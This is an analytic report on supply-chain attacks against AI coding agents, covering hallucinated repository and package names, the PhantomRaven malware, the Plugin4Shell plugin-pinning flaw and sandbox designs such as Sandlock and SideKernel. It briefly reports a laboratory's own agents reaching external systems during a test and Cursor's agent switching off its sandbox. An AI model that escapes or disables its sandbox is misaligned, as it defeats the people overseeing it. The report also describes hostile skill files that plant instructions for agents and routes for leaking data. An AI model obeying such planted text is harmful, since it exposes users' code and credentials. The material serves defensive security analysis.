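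### Projects too new for the model to know

The best measurement of the effect of search concerns code repositories, which have a similar weakness to packages. A GitHub address contains the owner's name and the project's name. Users often remember only the project, so a request such as "clone librepods" leaves the agent to work out who owns it. If the agent guesses an owner who does not exist, an attacker can register that name and put a malicious project at the guessed address.

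*Beware of Agentic Botnets* (Spira, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) calls this HalluSquatting. An attacker chooses a newly popular project, repeatedly asks several models where to find it, and registers the false address they give most often. The attacker's copy can contain instructions for the agent as well as hostile code, so the model's mistake can also expose the agent to indirect prompt injection.

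The researchers tested each stage separately.

| Test | Number of results | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Six models asked for a command to clone ten recent projects | 6,000 | 92.4 percent had the wrong owner |
| The same models asked for five well-known older projects | 3,000 | 0.9 percent had the wrong owner |
| Cursor's command-line agent, when it searched the web first | 939 | 93.4 percent were correct |
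| The same agent, when it did not search | 442 | 0.9 percent were correct |
| OpenClaw asked to install 14 chosen skills | 140 | 90.7 percent led to an unregistered name |
| Complete attacks on six coding assistants | 20 per test | 20 to 65 percent succeeded |

The 92 percent figure measures how models guess about projects they have probably never seen. An attacker could have registered the owner's name in only 27 percent of the runs, because many of the wrong owners were real accounts belonging to other people. An attacker could guess some of the available names without querying a model, since the models often used the project's name as the owner's name too.

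Better training alone is unlikely to solve this, because newer models will know the projects of 2025 but not those that become popular after their own training ends. Searching helps much more, but the agents searched inconsistently. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never searched when told to "clone" the main test project, while Gemini 3 Flash nearly always did. When asked to print a command instead, Claude usually searched and Gemini usually didn't. Search could also fail when two projects had similar names. Gemini searched every time for one such project and still gave the wrong owner in 55 percent of its answers. An agent's software should therefore require it to search and then check that the result is the project the user meant.

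Spira and colleagues report peak rates of 85 percent for cloning repositories and 100 percent for installing skills, which are folders of instructions and scripts that extend an agent. The 85 percent matches one assistant that fetched the false project in 17 of 20 trials. But another assistant, Windsurf, fetched it in all 20, so the peak for cloning in the paper's own tests was 100 percent.

These peaks do not measure how likely an ordinary user is to install something hostile. The repository attack used a single recent project, a request that left out the owner, and a false address that the researchers had already registered. Some assistants ran the planted code only after a second question, such as how to run the project. For skills, the researchers chose names that agents were likely to get wrong. One was "skill vetter", a tool for checking other skills. OpenClaw dropped "skill" and tried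 the unregistered name `vetter` in 38 of 40 attempts. The result is strong evidence about that name, but it may not hold for most of the more than 56,000 skills in the marketplace.

The companies disagreed about who was responsible. GitHub replied that letting people create projects under available names is expected behaviour. Anthropic said invented names were outside the scope of its programme for reporting security flaws. ClawHub, the marketplace for OpenClaw skills, accepted that the risk was real and said it was considering reserving risky names. It also said its scanning would stop a malicious skill. The researchers had not tested that claim, because they had published only harmless copies there, but they cite other work in which people bypassed such scanners.

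### A false name that spread by copying

A model needs to invent a package name only once to create a risk, as `react-codeshift` shows. The name looks like a blend of `jscodeshift` and `react-codemod`, two real tools for rewriting JavaScript programs. Eriksen's *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* traced it to a change of 17 October 2025 that added 47 model-written skills to a GitHub repository, apparently without human review. At least two of the skills contained instructions for agents to run the nonexistent tool.

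Other people copied the repository, and one user put the file into more than 30 projects. By the time Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido, registered the name on 14 January 2026, it appeared in 237 repositories. Nearly all were direct copies, and none was a major project. A copied skill file may still cause an agent to run `react-codeshift`, even if the agent uses a newer model that would never invent the name.

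Eriksen's empty package received about 74 downloads on the first day, which is normal because automated mirrors and scanners fetch new packages. It then received one to four a day, whereas downloads of similar unused names usually fall to zero. He concludes that agents were following the skill files. This is plausible, but download counts do not show who ran the command, and people could have made some of these downloads. Either way, somebody was trying to use a tool that had not existed the week before. Nobody was harmed, because Eriksen had registered the name before an attacker did.

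### PhantomRaven: real malware, uncertain cause

In October 2025 Koi Security reported finding 126 malicious npm packages, with more than 86,000 downloads, in a campaign it named PhantomRaven. The packages collected email addresses, details of the victim's computer, and the tokens that developers and automated build systems use to publish software.

The packages themselves looked harmless. Each depended on another package, hosted at a web address the attacker controlled instead of on npm. The npm website did not count this dependency, so it showed none. During installation, npm fetched the hidden package, whose install script ran the malware. The attacker could change that package at any time or, in principle, send different code to different victims.

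Koi Security says the attacker chose names that language models invent. One was `unused-imports`, which resembles the real package `eslint-plugin-unused-imports`. Either a model or a person could easily shorten the name that way. The company gives no example of a model producing any of these names, or of a conversation in which a victim received one. It also says it found other packages that depend on the malware and attributes this to AI recommendations, but it doesn't show how it knows.

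Some of the listed packages may also have other explanations. Names such as `airbnb-bev` and `@gitlab-lsp/workflow-api` look like companies' internal software. An attacker can publish a public package under an internal name and hope that a badly configured computer installs it. This method predates coding agents. Aikido is more careful and calls `unused-imports` only "potentially" an intentional case of slopsquatting.

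If each package drew the 60 to 100 first-day downloads that Eriksen considers normal, mirrors and scanners would account for about 8,000 to 13,000 of the total downloads. The rest could have come from developers, agents, build systems or further scanning, and the download count does not distinguish between them.

The attacker's purpose is also disputed. Misal and Raj (2026), of Endor Labs, found 88 more packages from three later waves. They later added to their report that the packages allegedly came from a known security researcher, who described them as research, and that no secrets appeared to have been taken. They still classified the packages as malware because the code collected much more than a researcher would need to count installations. That seems right, since a developer who runs such code cannot rely on its owner's intentions.

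PhantomRaven is therefore good evidence that a malicious package with a plausible name can reach many computers, but weak evidence that language models caused the installs. `react-codeshift`, which did no damage, remains the best-documented case of an invented name spreading through agents.

### What a registry lookup can tell an agent

Checking that a package exists before installing it is the usual advice, but it adds very little at the moment of installation, because an unregistered name would fail to install anyway and a name registered by an attacker passes the check. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) calls a lookup "structurally blind" to the latter case.

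A lookup is more useful earlier, when someone writes a skill or installation guide that others will copy. Checking the 47 skills before publication would have caught `react-codeshift` while it was still only an error.

The check can also reject correct code. Schipper gives the example of `@ember/service`, a valid part of the Ember framework that has no separate package on npm. Developers who see many false warnings may start ignoring them.

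*Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026), the 24 August paper that Schipper discusses, presents a detector meant to improve on a simple lookup. It checks whether a name exists on PyPI, then uses a statistical model to judge whether the package looks suspicious. Raj and Sahu tested the detector with 300 prompts on a small open model and passed the failures to a larger one. Half of its 179 warnings were for names already on PyPI, which a lookup alone would have missed.

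This does not mean that attackers held half of the names. Schipper looked up four of them. `tabula` formats text tables and last changed in 2012, while a developer who wants to extract tables from PDF files needs `tabula-py`. `haystack` dates from 2017. Nobody registered these to exploit coding agents, but they show that a real package can be the wrong one, which is reason enough not to rely on a lookup.

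Some of the warnings may have been false positives. The most common warning was for `pil`, which accounted for 36 of about 90 warnings for existing packages. Programs import the image library Pillow as `PIL`, and the detector reads import statements as well as install commands, so it may have flagged correct imports. Churilov removed the same kind of false positive from his own results.

The detector's output depends mostly on how many people maintain a package and whether it links to a GitHub page. These clues can identify neglected packages, but an attacker can add a second maintainer and a link within minutes. Raj and Sahu also found that the smaller model exhausted its retries on 0 to 10 percent of routine requests and 40 to 73 percent of prompts designed to provoke invented names. HalluSquatting's high figures also come from requests chosen to cause trouble.

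Other defences try to keep the model from inventing package names. *PackMonitor* intervenes while the model is writing. Spracklen and three colleagues have since proposed further training to discourage invented names. According to Churilov, that training uses the registry to decide which names are real, and its designers acknowledge that an attacker can mislead it by registering an invented name in advance.

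### Controls on what an agent may install

Restricting the agent to a list of approved packages is the strongest control here because it doesn't depend on recognising a malicious package. An invented name is not on the list, so the installation fails whether or not an attacker has registered it.

The list of approved packages has to apply to every route by which code can arrive. If an agent's sandbox can reach the public registry, GitHub or any other website, the agent can install an unapproved package from there. PhantomRaven's hidden dependencies came from an outside server, and Sonatype's *PhantomRaven* (2025) advises developers to look for dependencies that point to outside addresses. A company can close these routes by restricting the sandbox to an internal registry of approved packages. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) gives another reason to enforce the source outside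 the model. In its experiments with altered installation instructions, coding agents noticed bad package names much more reliably than bad sources.

Approval takes time, and an agent that has to wait a day for a library is much less useful. If a tired developer approves each request without checking it, the list of approved packages will soon include names the model invented. Whoever approves a package should start from the real project's website, not from the name the agent supplied. Even a careful reviewer cannot know that a genuine package will stay safe after its owner changes it.

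A waiting period takes less work. The installer refuses any package or version published within, say, the last week, which gives registries and security companies time to find malware. This would have kept out the altered version of Cline. It is less effective against slopsquatting, because the attacker may register a name months before a model suggests it.

A one-week wait would probably have let through a good number of the PhantomRaven packages. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Npm Malware Uses Invisible Dependencies to Infect Dozens of Packages*, at least 80 were still active when Koi published its report on 29 October 2025, and the attacker had uploaded that many during September and October. SC Media's *Dozens of info-stealing npm packages spread in new PhantomRaven attack waves* says that most of the later packages, published between November 2025 and February 2026, were also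 still available when Endor Labs reported them. A waiting period on the visible package would not have covered the hidden one, because the attacker could replace the hidden package's code after the wait.

Disabling install scripts would have stopped PhantomRaven in the form that Koi described, because its malware ran from one. It is a sensible default for packages that do not need a script. But an agent usually goes on to use the library it installs, so malicious code in the library itself can run when the agent tests its program. Disabling install scripts would also not have made `react-codeshift` safe if an attacker had controlled it, because the skill files called it through `npx`, which downloads a package and runs it immediately.

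An unapproved package, like an unfamiliar repository, is safest to try in a sandbox that holds no keys and can contact only approved addresses. PhantomRaven could not have fetched its hidden package from the attacker's server there, and it would have found no tokens.

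## A trusted plugin changed after review: the Plugin4Shell flaw

Controls on packages limit what a coding agent can install, but they may not cover the plugins that a developer adds to give the agent new abilities. On 6 August 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft, AWS, Vercel and Anysphere, the maker of Cursor, published a shared plugin format that bundles skills with settings for MCP servers, according to *Malicious Skill Files and the Agent Plugins Supply Chain* (2026). Claude Code's plugins can also contain hooks.

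In September 2026 the security company AIR reported that four popular coding agents could install plugin code that differed from the version someone had reviewed. AIR called the flaw Plugin4Shell. It put even users who had followed the usual advice and pinned each plugin to a reviewed version at risk.

### What a pin promises

Developers usually find plugins through a marketplace, a catalogue that lists each plugin and where to download it. The code often stays in a repository that the plugin's author controls, so the author can change it after the marketplace has reviewed it.

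Version pinning should prevent such changes from reaching users. The marketplace records the fingerprint of the version it reviewed, a 40-character string that the version-control program Git calculates from the files and their history. Changing any file changes the fingerprint. An agent that accepts only the version with the pinned fingerprint will ignore the author's later changes until the marketplace approves a new version and updates the pin.

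A pin covers only the files in the reviewed version, so it does not help when the harmful part is kept elsewhere, as in the 0DIN demonstration. The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* describes attackers who also kept the harmful part outside the skill's files, as AIR had done in an earlier experiment.

### Four agents that did not check

AIR found in May 2026 that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI requested the pinned version of a plugin but did not verify that they had received it. Someone who controlled the plugin's repository could make the request return different code, and the agent would still report that it had installed the pinned version. According to Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched*, AIR had working attacks on all four.

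The missing step is for the agent to look up the fingerprint of what it downloaded and stop if it differs from the pin. Constantin (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, describes the fix as one line of code.

The attacker has to control the plugin's repository. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) gives three ways this can happen: the author turns malicious, someone steals a maintainer's account, or the repository changes hands. The attack can work even if the people running the marketplace are honest and careful.

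AIR calls the attack "zero-click" because Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default, and each update repeats the faulty step. The term is accurate in that the victim does nothing, but existing users receive the changed code only when the marketplace updates the pin. An attacker would presumably have to publish a harmless update, wait for the marketplace to approve it, and then supply different code to the agents that fetch it.

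The danger also depends on where the plugin is stored. GitHub's hosting service blocks the trick that worked on Claude Code, Codex and Copilot, while Bitbucket and privately run Git servers allow it. In its headline, AIR puts the number of affected agents in the millions. An attacker could probably have reached fewer, because agents running those three products were exposed only if they used a plugin from a host that allowed the trick. Gemini CLI failed in a slightly different way, and GitHub's rule did not protect it.

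### Where the fixes stand

AIR told all four vendors in June and published its findings on 17 September.

| Agent | Vendor's response | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Fixed in version 2.1.179 | Released on 16 June; Anthropic confirmed the fix to AIR the next day |
| Codex | Fixed in version 0.146.0 | AIR verified the fix on 12 August |
| GitHub Copilot | No fix reported | Digital Matters found none in the list of changes on 27 September |
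| Gemini CLI | Google will not fix it | Google told AIR on 4 August that it was retiring the product |

Digital Matters published its check on 6 October, so the check doesn't show whether Copilot was still vulnerable in December 2026. A Copilot user would need to find a later release that is documented as verifying the plugin it has downloaded.

GitHub, which Microsoft owns, responded that its platform prevents the trick. The researchers replied that Copilot also accepts plugins hosted elsewhere, according to IlSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI*. The researchers have the better argument, because GitHub's documentation says that later changes to a repository cannot affect a pinned plugin, which is untrue if the plugin's server allows the trick. Microsoft could add the check or stop Copilot from accepting such servers.

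Gemini CLI users remain exposed, and Google advises them to move to Antigravity, which does not have the pinning system that the attack exploits. Moving removes this flaw, but unless Antigravity has another way to keep a plugin at its reviewed version, users also lose the protection that pinning was meant to provide.

Users could easily have missed the Claude Code fix. The notes for version 2.1.179 list nine changes, none about plugin pins, whereas OpenAI's changelog for Codex names the new check. As of 18 September, the flaw had no CVE number. Many companies decide what to update by checking their software against lists of CVE numbers, which would not have revealed Plugin4Shell.

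### AIR's counts and its claim to be first

AIR's *Plugin4Shell* presents the flaw as the latest step in a line of research. The company says that in an earlier project it built a malicious skill that spread to more than 26,000 agents. In another, called SkillJacking, it counted 925 skills hijacked through the repositories behind them, affecting 134,000 agents.

These are the company's own counts. The Hacker News (2026) and The Next Web both advised readers to be sceptical of the 26,000 figure, because AIR used the same report to advertise a managed skills marketplace it was launching. The SkillJacking figures warrant similar caution, because AIR's short summary does not make clear whether attackers had taken over the repositories or AIR had shown that they could. An "affected" agent may also be one that only had the skill installed.

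The evidence for Plugin4Shell itself is much better, because two of the vendors fixed it and OpenAI publicly described the check it had added.

AIR also calls Plugin4Shell "the first supply chain vulnerability of the AI agent ecosystem", arguing that earlier research attacked the model or the agent, while this flaw concerns the distribution of add-ons. But AIR's two earlier projects also concerned distribution. The company explains that marketplaces cannot fully fix Plugin4Shell because the fault is inside the agent, so it is an odd example of a flaw outside the agent.

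Others had found supply-chain attacks on agents before September. The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* reports a campaign that the security company Zenity Labs disclosed in August. Attackers published copies of real skills under similar names on skills.sh, a public registry run by Vercel, waited for people to download the copies, and then used them to steal credentials. One group of these skills had more than 1.7 million downloads, though Zenity warned that this was not the number of victims.

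The attackers on skills.sh misused a registry that was working as designed, while Plugin4Shell is a software defect that defeated the same safeguard in four products. AIR may have been the first to find a defect of that kind, but supply-chain attacks on coding agents were already well under way.

### Software that runs beside the agent

A sandbox may not stop a malicious plugin, because many sandboxes confine only the commands that the agent runs. The agent itself runs outside the sandbox, often along with its hooks and any local tool servers, and these have all the developer's permissions. A malicious plugin can start there without breaking out of the sandbox.

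OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, had another flaw in its own software. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Warn OpenCode Quietly Patched Critical RCE Flaw* reports that a malicious MCP server could run code on a Windows developer's machine while OpenCode was logging in to the server. The model did not write that code or issue a command to run it, so a sandbox around the model's commands would not have stopped it. Anomaly, the company behind OpenCode, said malicious MCP servers were outside its threat model, but it fixed the flaw on 28 September 2026 without a CVE number or a security advisory.

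A project's files can reach the same unprotected software. In Adversa AI's *TrustFall*, a cloned repository could run code outside the sandbox after one keypress, or with none on a machine that builds software automatically. An agent outside the sandbox may also be able to switch the sandbox off. Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026) describes a test in which Cursor's agent did this.

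The alternative is to run the whole agent in a container or virtual machine, as Docker does. NVIDIA's guidance for coding agents recommends this, with the code editor and everything it starts inside the sandbox.

| What needs containing | Only the commands in the sandbox | The whole agent in the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Programs the agent writes | Contained | Contained |
| Hooks and local tool servers | Often run with the developer's permissions | Contained, if the developer starts them there |
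| A plugin changed after review | Can reach the developer's files and keys | Can reach the project and whatever else the developer has put inside |
| The setting that turns the sandbox off | The agent may be able to change it | Out of reach, if the host controls it |
| The agent's key to its model service | Can stay away from the generated code | Inside with the generated code, unless a vault supplies it |

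The last row shows a drawback of putting everything in one sandbox. The sandbox has to let the agent connect to its model service, and hostile code inside may be able to use the same connection, as in the attack on Claude Cowork. If only commands run in the sandbox, the developer can cut the generated code off from the network completely while the agent outside continues to contact the model.

The two arrangements work best together. An outer sandbox can hold the agent, its plugins and its tool servers, while a stricter one inside it holds the generated code. The outer sandbox would then confine a malicious hook, and an ordinary program written by the model would have no network connection or keys.

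This setup takes more work. Some tool servers need to control a browser or a device on the developer's desk, and they may not work inside a virtual machine. A developer who leaves one outside has to trust it as much as any other program on her computer. The outer sandbox is most useful to people who install plugins from strangers. Someone who uses an agent without plugins or tool servers gains less from it, though it would still limit the damage from flaws in the agent itself, such as the symbolic-link flaw.

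Neither arrangement stops the text of a malicious skill from influencing the model. In *Malicious Skill Files and the Agent Plugins Supply Chain*, Yang and colleagues reported that of the 2,826 hostile skill files they tested in August 2026, about 96 percent succeeded on Gemini CLI and 72 to 74 percent on another agent, Qwen Code.

### The keys on a developer's machine

The Shai-Hulud worm of September 2025 shows why attackers want access to developers' computers. The worm, a program that spreads itself from one victim to the next, spread through npm packages and did not need a coding agent. When someone installed an infected package, an install script searched the machine for credentials.

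The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) said in an alert that month that the worm had compromised more than 500 packages. The worm searched for GitHub access tokens and keys for Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud services. It sent the stolen credentials to the attacker and also posted them in a public GitHub repository, where other criminals could collect them.

The worm then logged in to npm as the victim, added itself to the victim's other packages and published new versions. Each infected developer could pass it on to everyone who installed those packages. An office worker's computer may hold equally private documents, but it rarely holds credentials for publishing software that thousands of people install.

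In a 2026 test on its own machine, Forever Security attacked the browsers built into coding tools and collected npm tokens, files of project secrets and the keys used to log in to other computers. The attack began with one click on a local file. A plugin that runs with a developer's permissions can look for the same credentials, and Plugin4Shell could have given an attacker similar access through an automatic update.

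CISA advised developers to pin their npm packages to safe versions released before 16 September 2025. This was good advice because the worm spread by publishing new versions, and npm can compare each download with a fingerprint saved in the project and reject any that doesn't match. The four coding agents appeared to offer the same protection for plugins, but they didn't make this comparison.

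## Two sandboxes built for hostile code: Sandlock and SideKernel

Version pins, package lists and path checks are meant to keep hostile code off a developer's machine, and a sandbox has to limit the damage when they fail. In July 2026 a laboratory's own agents reached external systems during a test, so hostile behaviour can occur without an outside attacker.

Two sandboxes from 2026 are built for hostile code but put the boundary in different places. Sandlock (Wang and Zheng, 2026) confines individual commands on Linux using features the kernel already has, and those commands share the host's kernel. SideKernel, which Prasakis wrote for macOS, runs the whole agent in a microVM.

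Sandlock trusts the host's kernel, its own supervising program and the agent software that launches the commands, but assumes that a command may run an attacker's code or read an attacker's data. SideKernel treats the agent itself as the adversary and trusts nothing inside the virtual machine.

### Sandlock: limits on an ordinary process

Sandlock sets some rules before a command starts, such as which folders the command may read. It gives these to the kernel through Landlock, a Linux feature that lets an ordinary program give up access to files and network ports, and through seccomp, which filters system calls. When a decision depends on what the command does while running, the kernel pauses the system call and passes it to a supervisor, a separate process outside the sandbox. If the supervisor cannot decide safely, it refuses the call. None of this requires administrator rights.

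When an agent runs a build script under Sandlock and the script tries to write a file, the kernel checks whether the file is in a folder the policy allows. A write to the developer's `.zshrc` fails, even through a symbolic link. If the script writes inside the project, Sandlock can save the change in a separate folder and give the script a combined view, so the script reads its own edit while the original stays unchanged. When the command ends, the calling program can merge the changes, discard them or keep them for inspection.

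Sandlock handles accidents better than Yan's prototype, which restored files only if the command reported an error. Sandlock keeps the original files until someone merges the changes, whether or not the command reports an error. This protects the files only if that person reviews the changes before merging them.

These limits cover only the processes that Sandlock starts, so they don't cover an editing tool that runs outside the sandbox, like the one in Cursor's symbolic-link flaw. Sandlock has a second mode in which the agent's software restricts itself, but only the fixed rules work in that mode.

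To control network connections, Sandlock looks up each approved hostname once before the command starts and saves the resulting addresses. When the program tries to connect, the kernel pauses the request while the supervisor copies the destination, checks the copy against the saved addresses, and, if it matches, makes the connection itself. Using a copy prevents a hostile program from changing the address between the check and the connection. If the policy restricts only port numbers, the kernel enforces it without the supervisor. Looking up names in advance should also close the DNS route that researchers used against ChatGPT's and AWS's interpreters, provided the policy blocks the program from contacting a name server directly.

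To install a package, npm has to contact a registry and write to the project's library folder, but the tests that follow usually need no network. An application that uses Sandlock can give the supervisor a function to call whenever a new program starts. When the test runner starts, the function can withdraw network access for the rest of the run.

Wang and Zheng warn that a program's name is only a signal, since hostile code can rename a tool or rebuild it. Timing is also a problem, because a malicious install script runs before the tests, while the network is still open. Sandlock would keep the script away from keys in the developer's home folder, but the script could still read the project. A stricter policy would download the packages with install scripts turned off, cut the connection, and only then run the scripts, but legitimate scripts that download more files would fail.

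Sandlock can also split a job into stages with different permissions, connected by pipes. One stage might read a private file without any network access, while another contacts an outside service but cannot open the file. An attacker whose planted instructions take over one stage gets only that stage's permissions. The data passed between stages can still carry planted instructions, and the developer has to choose a sensible split.

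### What Sandlock costs and what it leaves out

On Wang and Zheng's test machine, Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds to a command's startup time. A trivial command took about 6 milliseconds in total with Sandlock and about 44 times as long with Docker. The difference adds up when an agent runs dozens of short commands a minute in separate sandboxes. Keeping one Docker container open can avoid most of the delay, but later commands are then exposed to whatever earlier ones left behind.

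Redis, a fast in-memory database, handled about 75,000 requests a second with or without Sandlock, and about a quarter fewer in Docker. This test used only the fixed rules, so it does not measure how much the supervisor slows a program. In a separate test in which the supervisor handled each message, a short exchange took 55 microseconds instead of 20. The difference is trivial beside a call to a language model, which takes a tenth of a second or more. The published measurements do not include the delay from intercepting file operations. A developer who uses the reversible workspace may notice that delay during an installation, which can write thousands of small files.

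Wang and Zheng exclude four kinds of attack from Sandlock's threat model: kernel vulnerabilities, side channels (working out secrets from traces such as timing), local attackers who already have special privileges, and deliberate exhaustion of the kernel's shared resources. The last exclusion matters for Sandlock's memory limit, which counts only what a program requests through certain system calls. Wang and Zheng consider this sufficient for buggy code, but recommend cgroups, the kernel's own resource limits, against a program that looks for calls Sandlock does not count.

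The Sandlock paper also says that a microVM is still the right choice when hostile customers share a machine. Sandlock is therefore built for a developer's own computer, where it restricts code much more tightly than an ordinary process does, with little overhead.

### SideKernel: a virtual machine for the agent

Running `sidekernel` in a project folder starts a temporary virtual machine with its own Linux kernel. Claude Code runs inside it, along with the skills and plugins that SideKernel copies from the Mac, so the sandbox also confines a plugin that someone altered after review.

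SideKernel shares the project folder with the virtual machine in both directions, so a write inside the folder immediately changes the developer's real file. A write anywhere else changes only the virtual machine's disk. If the agent needs another file from the Mac, it has to ask, and the user approves the transfer outside the sandbox.

Prasakis accepts that the agent may read, edit or destroy anything in the project. SideKernel does not hold changes back for review, so the developer needs a separate copy to recover from an accident. An attacker can also reach the Mac through the shared folder. If the agent adds a command to a build script, the command will run with the developer's permissions the next time she builds the project outside the sandbox.

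SideKernel controls network access with a single switch. When it is off, the agent can contact any outside address. When it is on, the agent can contact only Anthropic's service, which Claude needs in order to work. Restoring full access requires the user's approval. The user cannot approve a chosen list of other addresses, an option that all four of the other sandboxes Prasakis tested offer.

Traffic can also flow from the Mac to the sandbox. If the agent starts a web server in the virtual machine, SideKernel automatically makes it available at a local address on the Mac, which is convenient for a developer testing a website. Prasakis accepts the risk that a malicious agent will present a hostile service there, such as a fake login page.

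Without a list of approved addresses, installing a package from a public registry requires giving the virtual machine access to the whole internet. The install script cannot read the Mac's other files, and a small proxy on the Mac keeps Claude's key out of the virtual machine, but the script can read the project and send it anywhere. Prasakis wants SideKernel to prevent data theft, yet the network is fully open when a stranger's code first runs.

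An installed package disappears with the virtual machine unless someone runs `save` inside it. This command adds the changes to an image that later sandboxes start from. Prasakis describes approval prompts for fetching files and reopening the network, but none for saving, and lists no risk for this feature. If there is no prompt, an agent under an attacker's control could save malware into the image and reach the developer's next project. SideKernel's threat model gives the agent full control inside the virtual machine, so the approval for `save` should come from the Mac.

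Prasakis published no measurements of startup time or speed. The evaluation uses 23 tests to check whether a sandbox has particular features, such as pasting an image or keeping an installed package. SideKernel and Docker's sandbox each passed 19, and the other three products that worked passed 12. The results can help someone choose a convenient tool, but they are weak evidence of containment. SideKernel's developer designed and ran the tests, and the code has not had a formal security review.

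The case for SideKernel's security therefore rests on its architecture. A flaw in the virtual machine's Linux kernel is not enough to attack the Mac directly, which is an advantage over Sandlock, which leaves kernel flaws out of its threat model.

### When the approved address is the way out

Both designs must let the agent contact something outside the sandbox, so what they filter matters as much as where the filter runs. Wang and Zheng point out that approving an IP address is not enough, since an attacker's site may share that address with a service the agent needs.

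Sandlock can also filter web requests by method, host and path. Filtering by method lets a rule allow downloads from a host but block uploads to it. This is useful during an installation, when a malicious script could carry its author's own npm token and use it to publish the developer's files as a package. A filter that allows all requests to npm would not stop this.

The leak from Claude Cowork, which went through the attacker's own Anthropic account, used the same weakness. A rule that permitted only the functions Cowork needed might have blocked the upload. Checking whose account the request used would have been safer still. A proxy outside the sandbox can do this by removing any key the program supplies and inserting the user's own, so that an upload goes to the user's account.

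SideKernel's proxy inserts the user's key, but Prasakis does not say whether it removes any key already in the request. This matters because SideKernel's network switch does not block the service that the Cowork attacker used.

Most of these services encrypt their traffic, so Sandlock has to decrypt requests to filter them by path. This works only if the program trusts a certificate that the sandbox supplies. Decryption is off by default. Without it, Sandlock checks the destination of an encrypted connection but cannot read the request.

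### Containers, microVMs and old software

*AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) compares five sandbox products and their engines, the software that isolates the code. Its data run to May 2026 and do not cover Sandlock or SideKernel, but they are useful for judging how much a separate kernel helps.

Andronchik and Lokhmakov label their threat model "T0.H2.N2", a label from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). The letters stand for the three kinds of isolation in AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*: tooling, host and network. The numbers presumably give a level for each. In this threat model, one operator runs untrusted code on infrastructure the operator trusts. Andronchik and Lokhmakov exclude attacks between customers, side channels, attacks on the software that manages the sandboxes, and live exploitation of unpublished flaws.

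The label is an odd choice for a threat model because AISI uses these categories to classify sandboxes, not opponents. A sandbox can isolate a host equally well from a careless program and a determined attacker. Andronchik and Lokhmakov call the code "untrusted" in one place and "actively hostile" in another. When AISI released its toolkit, its main concern was agents damaging infrastructure by accident, though it was also running more tests of deliberate escape. The study's written description and exclusions therefore define its threat model more reliably than the label does, and they make the study a poor guide for a public service with hostile users.

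The study measured each product's "attack surface" by trying 14 kernel features and devices that attackers have used and counting how many the product left accessible.

| Product | Type of isolation | Risky features within reach, of 14 | Published flaws that might allow escape, over 24 months | Engine updates as of May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arrakis | MicroVM (Cloud Hypervisor) | 12 | 1 | Same version for 471 days |
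| e2b, run by the customer | MicroVM (Firecracker) | 7 | 2 | Same version for 399 days |
| microsandbox | MicroVM (libkrun) | 11 | 0 | New version every one to three months |
| gVisor | Substitute kernel that handles most system calls | 5 | 0 | Current |
| daytona | Container (runc) | 11 | 4 | Current |

The container engine had the most escape flaws, as its design would suggest. A container is also exposed to flaws in the host's kernel, and the Linux kernel had about 3,500 published vulnerabilities in the same 24 months. Sandboxed code cannot reach most of them, let alone use them to escape, but Sandlock still leaves out a lot by excluding kernel vulnerabilities from its threat model.

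However, Daytona is a poor representative of containers in general, because it runs its containers in a privileged mode that turns off several of Docker's usual protections. A more carefully configured container would expose fewer features.

Products with stronger isolation were not always better patched. Cloud Hypervisor and Firecracker released fixes on the day they announced their flaws, but arrakis and e2b kept shipping older versions. Arrakis missed 12 releases, two of which fixed serious vulnerabilities. Daytona has the weakest type of isolation, but its users received every recent fix through Docker. A company choosing a microVM therefore needs to check which version the product includes and who updates it. E2b does not publish the version its own cloud service runs, so that version could not be checked.

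A small attack surface doesn't guarantee safety either. Firecracker allows only 55 system calls, the fewest of any engine in the study that had a complete list, yet both of its recent flaws could affect the host. One was in the program that confines Firecracker, and let an attacker overwrite files on the host through a symbolic link. Neither flaw had a published exploit that took over the whole machine.

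gVisor complicates the usual ranking. NVIDIA considers it better than a fully shared kernel, but says its guarantees may be weaker than those of full virtualization. In the study, it had the smallest attack surface and no published escape flaws. Andronchik and Lokhmakov call its security the strongest on five of their six measures, although their own rankings put it first on only three. The measurements are a good reason to consider gVisor, but two years of published flaws in five engines cannot settle which design is safer. It also costs some compatibility, because programs that depend on certain newer kernel features fail under it.

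A microVM has a practical advantage for coding agents because it can run its own copy of Docker's background service. Developers often want an agent to build and run containers, which requires access to that service, but sharing the host's copy would give the agent a way around the sandbox. The University of Cambridge's *Docker sandboxes for agentic AI* explains that in Docker's microVM sandbox, the agent uses a separate copy inside the virtual machine and cannot see or control the host's containers.

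### What a passed test establishes

Wang and Zheng ran ten checks on Sandlock, and all ten came out as the policy required. For example, Sandlock blocked a read outside the permitted folders and a connection to an unapproved host. These results show that the rules work on the routes tested, but not that they would stop an attack by an untested route, like the one that defeated n8n's first fix within a day.

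Andronchik and Lokhmakov decided against replaying old attacks for a similar reason. A replay tests only one exploit, and a slightly different exploit of the same kind might succeed even if that one fails. Their own count of risky features can instead overstate the risk, because a program may be able to reach a feature without being able to exploit it.

They also describe SandboxEscapeBench, which plants a vulnerability in a real container and tests whether an agent can exploit it. This is a sensible test of an agent's skill at escaping, but it does not measure how many unknown vulnerabilities an ordinary sandbox contains.

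Fuzzing, which feeds a program large numbers of unusual inputs until something breaks, can find flaws that nobody thought to test for. Cloud Hypervisor had 18 fuzzing programs, including one for the disk code that contained its recent escape flaw, but the project's automated checks compiled these programs without running them. A security researcher from another project, Qubes OS, found the flaw by hand. Running the disk code's fuzzer might have exposed it sooner.

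For the same reason, libkrun's lack of published vulnerabilities is weak evidence that it is safe. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found no public fuzzing or academic study of it, so perhaps nobody has searched it thoroughly for vulnerabilities.

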